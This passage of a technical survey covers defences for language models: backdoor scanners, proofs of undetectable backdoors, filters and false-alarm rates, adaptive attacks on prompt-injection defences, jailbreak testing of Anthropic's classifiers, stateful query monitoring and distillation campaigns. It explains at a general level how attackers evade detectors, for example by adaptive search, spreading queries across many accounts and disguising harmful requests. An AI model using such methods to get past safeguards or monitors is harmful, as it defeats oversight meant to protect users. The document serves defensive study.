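Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for malicious code in model files, but that doesn't find behaviour hidden in the weights. To detect such behaviour, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), that extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. It works because language models tend to memorise the examples used to implant a backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, generates 510 different continuations, and collects fragments that recur in the output.

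The scanner then adds each fragment to a few harmless questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model gives little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates to see whether any changes the model's behaviour. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

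The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Even at a rate of 5 percent, about 50 of every 51 warnings on a public hub would be false if one model in a thousand had a backdoor.

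Two older scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same models. On backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the new scanner had a detection rate of 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for BAIT and 42 percent for ICLScan. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. Their claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour holds for the search for candidates, but the final test used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that did something else, such as adding a recipient to an e-mail, might need a new measure.

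The scanner also depends on the trigger showing up in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive style of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used only one text-generation setting and did not run the complete scanner, but it supports the limitation acknowledged by Bullwinkel and colleagues that their method was designed for fixed triggers.

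The company has more information when it checks its own fine-tuning, because it can compare the model before and after. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had adjusted the weights in smaller steps than usual. After the researchers corrected for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, and the earlier errors suggest that a company should test such a detector on clean models trained with its own methods before relying on it.

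A backdoor that gets past these checks may still be detectable when someone uses the trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common method for speeding up large language models, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model rejects more guesses because the draft model doesn't predict the sudden change in behavior. In the main experiments, at most 0.3 percent of inputs with a trigger looked normal by this measure. Most false alarms came from harmless requests with short answers. The draft model has to be trustworthy, because if the same vendor planted the same backdoor in both models, both would produce the malicious answer.

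### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a good enough detector could find every backdoor. In its example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

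The contractor delivers a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can turn any input *x* into a very similar input x′ that receives the opposite answer. Let *h* be the classifier that honest training would have produced. The backdoor is *undetectable* if every detector *D* that runs in a feasible time satisfies

| P(D(h̃) = "backdoor") − P(D(h) = "backdoor") | ≤ ν

where ν is too small to be of any use. In other words, the detector raises the alarm about as often for honest models as for backdoored ones.

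The first of the paper's two main results applies to any classifier, but only if the detector can only send inputs and see the answers. The backdoored model checks whether small details of the input hide a valid digital signature, and gives the opposite answer if they do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so nobody without it can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. However, someone who can read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

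The second result holds even if the detector sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, which transforms the input with randomly chosen waves, then learns how to combine the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases the contractor uses the correct data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor in the first kind would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. In the second, it would require detecting a faint pattern hidden in random data, a task known as sparse PCA.

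Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This seems right, but scanners could still catch the backdoors most attackers know how to make, because the theorem only rules out a detector that catches every backdoor. Their result for detectors that can read the weights also doesn't cover the deep networks behind language models. The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the training. Someone who can only publish poisoned web pages has much less power, and they suggest that spectral signatures would probably expose backdoors made that way. For the e-mail assistant, a clean scan is therefore some evidence against poisoning by strangers, but only weak evidence against a backdoor planted by a skilled and malicious vendor.

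The theorem also limits what proofs of robustness can achieve. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, and someone planted an undetectable backdoor in that method. No feasible test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one, yet a small change could fool it on every input. A fast verifier that reliably confirmed the honest classifier's robustness would distinguish the two, so no such verifier can exist if the backdoor is undetectable.

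A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. The buyer can require a cryptographic proof that the contractor carried out the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. Producing this proof takes much more work than the training itself. It also helps only buyers who can specify the whole procedure, and many hire a contractor because they can't. The buyer can instead train the delivered model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive this. A third option is to add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, so that the hidden change that triggers the backdoor no longer works. The buyer then needs to know how large that change could be, and a contractor who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

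## Detecting manipulated inputs and harmful outputs before release

A backdoor or an injection does harm only when the model's output reaches a person or program that acts on it. A company that can't rule out these attacks can still check each exchange while the assistant is running. The checking program, called a *detector*, is usually a smaller learned model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It often requires no change to the main model, so it is one of the easier protections to add.

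### Where a detector can sit

An *input filter* checks text before it reaches the model. In the e-mail assistant, it would scan each incoming message and hold back suspicious ones. It checks the text without information about what the model would do with it, so a message that looks like ordinary office business can pass and still mislead the model.

A *probe* is a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe, so a company that uses a vendor's model over the internet depends on the vendor to do it.

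An *output filter* reads what the model produces, whether an answer for the employee or a request to use a tool. It has more information than an input filter because it can examine what the model is about to do.

Wherever the detector is placed, it prevents harm only if it acts before release. If ordinary code holds each outgoing e-mail until the filter approves it, a message the filter rejects never leaves the company. If the filter checks the sent folder a minute later, the company finds out about the leak but can't undo it. Answers on a screen are harder to hold back, because a language model writes one token at a time and users like to see the text as it appears. A detector can check the text in short batches and cut the answer off at the first alarm, but the user has already seen whatever appeared before that.

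### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95 percent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Each day it raises

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. In general, if a share π of exchanges are attacks, and the detector flags a share *d* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless exchanges, the share of alarms that are real is

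πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are this rare, the false-positive rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *d*. Catching every attack would add only five true alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999 percent of the time, compared with about 99.9 percent for this detector.

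How much harm false alarms do depends on how the service responds to them. If it automatically refuses flagged requests, one harmless request in a thousand fails, which many services could tolerate. If employees spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 336 hours of work a day. The same detector can therefore be accurate enough for blocking requests but far too inaccurate for compiling a list of suspects.

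The 95 percent is also only a test result, and real attackers can look for attacks that the detector misses.

### What a robust detector would imply

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors of altered images. Researchers had published many such detectors on the assumption that noticing an alteration is easier than classifying the altered image correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε could build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, so strong claims about detectors deserve suspicion.

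In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust on an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects. The new classifier has to give a label every time. When it receives a possibly altered image x̂, it takes these steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
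2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. Call it x′.
3. Return the detector's label for x′.

Suppose the attacker moved *x* by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search can't come up empty, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image, but that image can't be far from *x*:

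d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within this distance, the detector either gives the right label or rejects. It accepted x′, so its label for x′ is right.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111, but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of the two is closer.

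Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because the search is intractable for a neural network. It is still informative because it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim about a detector is probably wrong if it implies a classifier far better than any that researchers have built.

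He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied implausibly good classifiers. One detector supposedly handled 75 percent of CIFAR-10 images under changes of size 2.9 (the square root of the summed squared changes), which implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy under changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30 percent. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace a 3 with an 8. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account.

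The option to reject inputs does have some value. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39 percent for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37 percent for changes of up to 8/255. The detector thus handled changes twice as large with similar accuracy, which closely matches the factor of two in the theorem.

The proof requires a measure of distance in which going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't have this property, and text has no agreed measure of distance. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filters for prompt injections must fail. Evidence about how well those filters work comes from attacking them.

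### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A *static* test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence. An *adaptive* test lets the attacker study the defence and revise the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive tests on twelve published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The defences belong to four families:

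- **Prompting.** The developer adds wording that marks outside text or repeats the user's request after it.
- **Training.** The developer trains the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** A separate model looks for attacks in the input or output.
- **Secret knowledge.** The system runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result and revises the most promising versions. Attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

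The two kinds of test gave very different results for MetaSecAlign, a trained defence. Its developers reported a 2 percent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. Training did make the model slightly harder to attack. The median successful attack took 37 attempts, compared with 14 against Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on.

The table shows AgentDojo results for the defences that Nasr and colleagues combined with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two defences rely on prompting, the next four are filters, and MELON uses secret knowledge.

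| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if adjusted to flag fewer harmless texts. PromptGuard hardly interfered with ordinary work but stopped few attacks. Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a filter can't block them without also blocking real instructions.

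As with GPT-5.5, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so they can't be used to test whether a filter helps. The adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time, with or without PromptGuard.

MELON looks for tool calls that don't depend on the user's request. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the data that the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the data probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B, the adaptive attack succeeded 76 percent of the time even though the attacker didn't know about this check, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. The rate rose to 95 percent when the attacker knew how MELON worked, as real attackers could, since the method is published.

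The tests also included a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo agents for $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge had at least one successful attacker. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The people collectively succeeded on all 29, and the search succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each combination while the search had a single run. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent.

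These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to the e-mail assistant wouldn't have. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and use the filters' confidence scores to check whether each revision was an improvement. Nasr and colleagues chose large budgets because security researchers usually ask whether a defence can hold against a well-equipped attacker who knows its design. Most attacks needed less than the full budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 13 and 46 attempts, depending on the defence.

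The missing confidence score may not protect the company much, either. Of the four filters, only Model Armor is proprietary, so if the company uses one of the others, an attacker can probably run a copy, practise against it while seeing its scores, and send only the message that passed. The attacker would still have to guess how the assistant's own model will respond.

Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which is roughly what static tests measure. They did not test CaMeL and similar designs because those designs follow a fixed plan, which already rules out most of the selected attacks.

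### A detector for one narrow subject

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* have a better record. They are meant to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical weapons. Anthropic then trains the detectors on artificial examples generated from those rules.

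According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to a system that used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Testers got past the older system by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on their own. They scattered a forbidden request through innocent material, or had the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt.

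These attacks also made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32 percent with another. The variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

One of the successor's three changes is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt and checks each new batch of tokens as the model writes it. This made attacks harder but used 50 percent more computation than the old pair.

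A *cascade* saves compute by screening every exchange with a lightweight detector and passing only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive detector. The first detector can raise many false alarms without annoying users because its alarms trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

The cheapest first stage turned out to be a probe on the main model's activations. At each token *t*, the probe calculates a score

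z_t = w · a_t + b

where a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. In an example that the researchers give, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

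Like any detector that judges text before the end, the probe is difficult to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins just like a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating such an opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score. This gives very little weight to openings that look harmless and heavy weight to confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

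If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built on a small language model examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges. At these rates, on the imaginary service with 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier would check 550,000 exchanges and the system would refuse 5,000. If 100 of the exchanges were attacks, at least 98 percent of the refusals would be false alarms, even if the system caught every attack. However, these automatic refusals would affect only one user request in 2,000.

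### How strong the evidence is

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version with eight forbidden questions. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added computation, compared with the old system | Traffic refused |
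|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a *universal* jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. This test was much more demanding than one using a fixed list of attacks, because testers could revise their attacks and earn up to $35,000 for a good one.

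The new system clearly reduces cost, but its improvement in security over the old system is less certain. At the old system's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, half of their questions and the models being protected.

Most of the 87 percent drop in refusal rate that Anthropic advertises can't come from the new design. Anthropic measures the drop from the original 0.38 percent, but the version of the old design in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

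Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, mention several other weaknesses. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that lacked the probe, though this took automated tools and a lot of effort. Some successful attacks exploited ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, and even a perfect classifier would not stop such attacks.

They also ran a static test comparing probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreaks. In this test, they counted an attack as blocked if the detector raised an alarm at any point in the answer, even though a user might already have read something harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the detectors look better than they are.

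### Why it holds up better than general filters

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies define success. An injection succeeds against an AgentDojo agent if it causes one wrong action, whereas a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's test requires detailed answers to at least six difficult questions. Anthropic's testers accessed the protected model through an API, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report giving them the detector's scores. The figures from the two studies therefore can't show how much better one detector is than another.

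The Anthropic system is still likely to be harder to beat because it covers a narrow subject. Few ordinary users ask about anything close to it, so developers can set a strict threshold without refusing much legitimate work. A prompt injection filter can't rely on a narrow subject, because the same sentence, such as "Send the contract to this address", can be a normal request from an employee or an attack in a stranger's e-mail.

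A detector that judges the prompt and the answer together also limits the attacker's options. An attacker who disguises a request must hide the meaning of the whole exchange from the detector while leaving the model able to give a useful answer. An injected instruction, however, only needs to trigger an action, which may look routine.

Anthropic also keeps updating its detectors. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences, and that Anthropic used them to improve its filters. This helps against reported attacks, but users remain exposed until the update arrives.

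Claude Fable 5 shows how updating detectors has greater drawbacks when they cover a broader subject. Its detectors also cover cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to the model after learning of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, and that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

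Anthropic then trained a new detector that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. But the new detector also flags more harmless requests during everyday programming, and users had already complained that the first version was too strict.

### What outside testers have found since

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models. It ran 1,500 attacks on each, built from more than 60 publicly known techniques. The harmful requests covered weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

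*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, the search cost more than $14,200 and found none. FAR.AI attributes the difference to several independent layers of protection in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

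The test used known techniques and deliberately left out more complex attacks that change in response to the model, so it is closer to a static test. It is good evidence that two of the models fail against easily available attacks, but much weaker evidence of how the other two would fare against a determined specialist. FAR.AI had also tested earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers for the company, so Anthropic may have been better prepared for its methods.

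The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested whether a determined specialist could get past a detector. Its February 2026 paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, describes what the institute's researchers believe is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacking program received only the detector's decision to block or allow each attempt, so hiding the confidence score did not stop it. The resulting jailbreak also worked on harmful questions that the program had not used to develop it.

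Answers to those questions are scored by how many specific technical details they contain. The attack raised the average score from 0 to 25.5 percent, and to 68 percent when the researchers also worked on the wording of their requests. The attack cost about $330. A similar attack on OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 cost about $210 and reached 75.6 percent.

The attack seems to have targeted the first generation of the classifiers, since UK AISI describes the target as the system that had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human testing, with only one complete success against it. It is unclear whether the successor would have resisted the attack. The low price also excludes months of development. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help.

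Both companies have since added protections against this attack, but UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough. Its program needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, from accounts that were exempt from bans. A detector that judges each exchange separately cannot identify such a campaign, but a service that monitored its traffic as a whole would almost certainly notice it.

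## Attacks that need many queries: monitoring traffic and limiting leakage

Several attacks depend on sending a model many queries. Attackers need them to search automatically for text that a detector will miss, to copy a model, and often to find out whose records a model was trained on. Defenders can look for patterns across many queries or make each answer less informative.

### Why one query is rarely enough

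A classifier that returns one of ten labels reveals at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information per query, while even a small neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers. An attacker who wants to copy a model therefore collects many answers and trains another model on them. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

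Someone searching for an altered image that fools a classifier has the same problem. Without the model's weights, they can't calculate which changes to make, so they have to try small ones and see how the classifier's answer changes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran two such attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. Both always succeeded, but one needed about 14,700 queries per image on average and the other about 325,000.

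Membership inference does not always require many queries. A model tends to give more confident predictions for records it was trained on, but also for records that are easy to predict, so the attacker has to compare its prediction for a record with its predictions for similar ones. Testing a long list of records this way takes many queries, but an attacker interested in a single patient might need only a few, which a traffic monitor would probably miss.

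### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A *stateful* detector remembers earlier queries. The one that Chen and colleagues built handles each new image like this:

1. A small neural network, the encoder *E*, turns the image *x* into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to images that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries from the same account that are closest to the new one, x₁ to x₅₀, and calculates the average distance, d = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.
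3. If *d* is below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of a likely attack. Otherwise it stores the 256 numbers for later comparisons.
4. After a flag, the service clears the account's history and can ban the account. It may wait for a random number of further queries first, so that the attacker can't tell which one gave them away.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary training images sent in random order. At that rate, a customer who sent 50,000 varied images would be flagged about 50 times, so a service could hardly ban customers for a single flag. This calculation leaves out the similar images that real customers may also send, such as frames from a video.

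The detector raised an average of 288 alarms during the shorter attack and 6,377 during the longer one. That is one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm. Both attacks still succeeded every time because the test assumed that a banned attacker would open a new account and continue. Chen and colleagues therefore measured protection by the number of accounts an attack would use up. When they disguised the longer attack's queries, for example by changing the brightness, the attack still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

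Stateful detection can't catch an attacker who trains a substitute model, finds an image that it misclassifies, and sends only that image to the real service. This attack doesn't always work, but it leaves no series of similar queries to detect.

### One history for all accounts

Keeping a separate query history for each account gives little protection if fake accounts are cheap, because an attacker who sends no more than 50 similar queries from each account never triggers the detector. The shorter attack would need about 295 accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) considers this easy to do and therefore calls the per-account detector trivially breakable.

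*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts. Storing and comparing whole images would take too much storage and computation, so the detector keeps a fingerprint of each image, made of hashes of many small parts of it. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes, so the detector can quickly find and reject a query that closely matches an earlier one. The operator has to empty the database from time to time, perhaps daily. *Blacklight* estimates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

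Blacklight originally reported that none of the attacks it tested succeeded, including some with disguised queries. Feng and colleagues then adapted the attacks to Blacklight and three other stateful detectors, and the best versions succeeded almost 100 percent of the time on several datasets. Each rejection helped the attackers by showing that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The researchers also tried several changes to the detectors, but the success rates stayed high. A query history shared across accounts stops attackers from avoiding detection by using extra accounts, but they can still make their queries less similar.

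A newer detector, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), also tracks how the model's answers change during a series of queries. The paper reports that the answers to an attack's queries are correlated over time, which gives the detector a second signal when the inputs no longer look similar. The detector's developers tested it against attacks designed to evade it, but Blacklight's developers had done the same, so tests by outsiders will be more informative.

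### Adding up weak signals

Similarity between submitted images can indicate an attack on an image classifier, but someone attacking a language model can reword every message. *Batch-level monitoring* combines weaker signals from many exchanges, such as filter alarms, traffic volume and timing.

Suppose a filter flags one in 1,000 harmless exchanges and one in 50 of an attacker's. When attackers are rare, a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. But after 1,000 exchanges, an honest account has an average of one alarm and an attacker's account has an average of 20. If the service investigates accounts with at least ten alarms, it will catch the attacker more than 99 percent of the time. An honest account has about one chance in nine million of reaching ten, provided its alarms are independent. In practice they often aren't, because a security researcher may ask suspicious-looking questions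 all day.

The same attacker could send one message from each of 1,000 accounts. No account would then have more than one alarm, and the 20 flagged accounts would be hard to tell apart from all the honest users' accounts with a single alarm. The service has to find something that connects the accounts, such as a shared payment card, before it can add up their alarms.

UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring because its automated attack on single-exchange classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

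### The copying of Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of spreading more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in order to train their own models on the answers.

| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts or identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to particular researchers |
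| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

The traffic stood out from normal use because it was heavy, repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable abilities, mainly reasoning, programming and tool use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis. One such request is ordinary, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

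Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that these took place over weeks to months. Many honest customers must use Claude at least as much. The accounts often belonged to resellers' networks, which replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

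The three companies had not responded publicly or to press enquiries when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Fox News received no replies either. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, which comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company also uses the episode to argue for export controls. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including these three, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. This supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the US developers.

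Even if every detail of Anthropic's account is correct, it detected the activity late. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but the campaign still totaled more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The copying apparently continued. Lawfare reports a later claim by Anthropic that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, an average of only about 26 exchanges per account per day. A per-account limit strict enough to prevent this would also affect many paying customers.

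Developers can make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it says attackers exploited most often. It also shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud providers, because one attack campaign may use several of them. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use.

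They also advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which would make those answers less useful for training. This is riskier than a ban because a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. The same advisory reports that the accused companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures.

The company with the e-mail assistant can monitor its traffic more easily than a public service can. Its employees can't create thousands of fake accounts, so it can count each person's queries reliably. Strangers can write from as many addresses as they like, but the company can compare incoming messages across all its mailboxes. A hundred slightly different versions of the same odd request would stand out, even if each employee received only one.

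### Returning less with each answer

Many classifiers return a score for each possible label, which gives an attacker much more information than the label alone. Suppose a small change to a scanned invoice lowers the score for "invoice" from 0.9731 to 0.9728. The attacker learns that the change helped. If the service rounds scores to two decimal places, both versions score 0.97, and the attacker has to make larger changes or send more queries. Rounding has little effect on honest customers if they only need to know which documents a person should check.

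Withholding the scores altogether slows the search further but doesn't prevent it. The two attacks that Chen and colleagues tested always succeeded with labels alone. Membership inference works less well without scores, but it can still work because a model usually gives the right label more often for records it was trained on.

A language model's scores can even reveal some of its weights. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they had recovered essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. That layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary as

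z = W h

where *h* is a list of numbers from the layer before and *W* is the matrix of weights. In Ada, *h* has only 1,024 numbers, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The scores are therefore heavily constrained, and enough of them reveal both the length of *h* and, up to a mathematical ambiguity, the matrix *W*.

The attack relied on interfaces that returned detailed scores and also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. It had recovered only one layer, which wasn't enough to run a copy of either model. Still, the case shows that two features that are harmless separately can leak information when combined.

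Hiding scores protects much less against distillation, because the copier wants the text of the answers, which is also what customers pay for. A developer can hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, since that reasoning is especially useful for training. But according to Anthropic, DeepSeek got similar material by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

### Limiting what a model can reveal about one record

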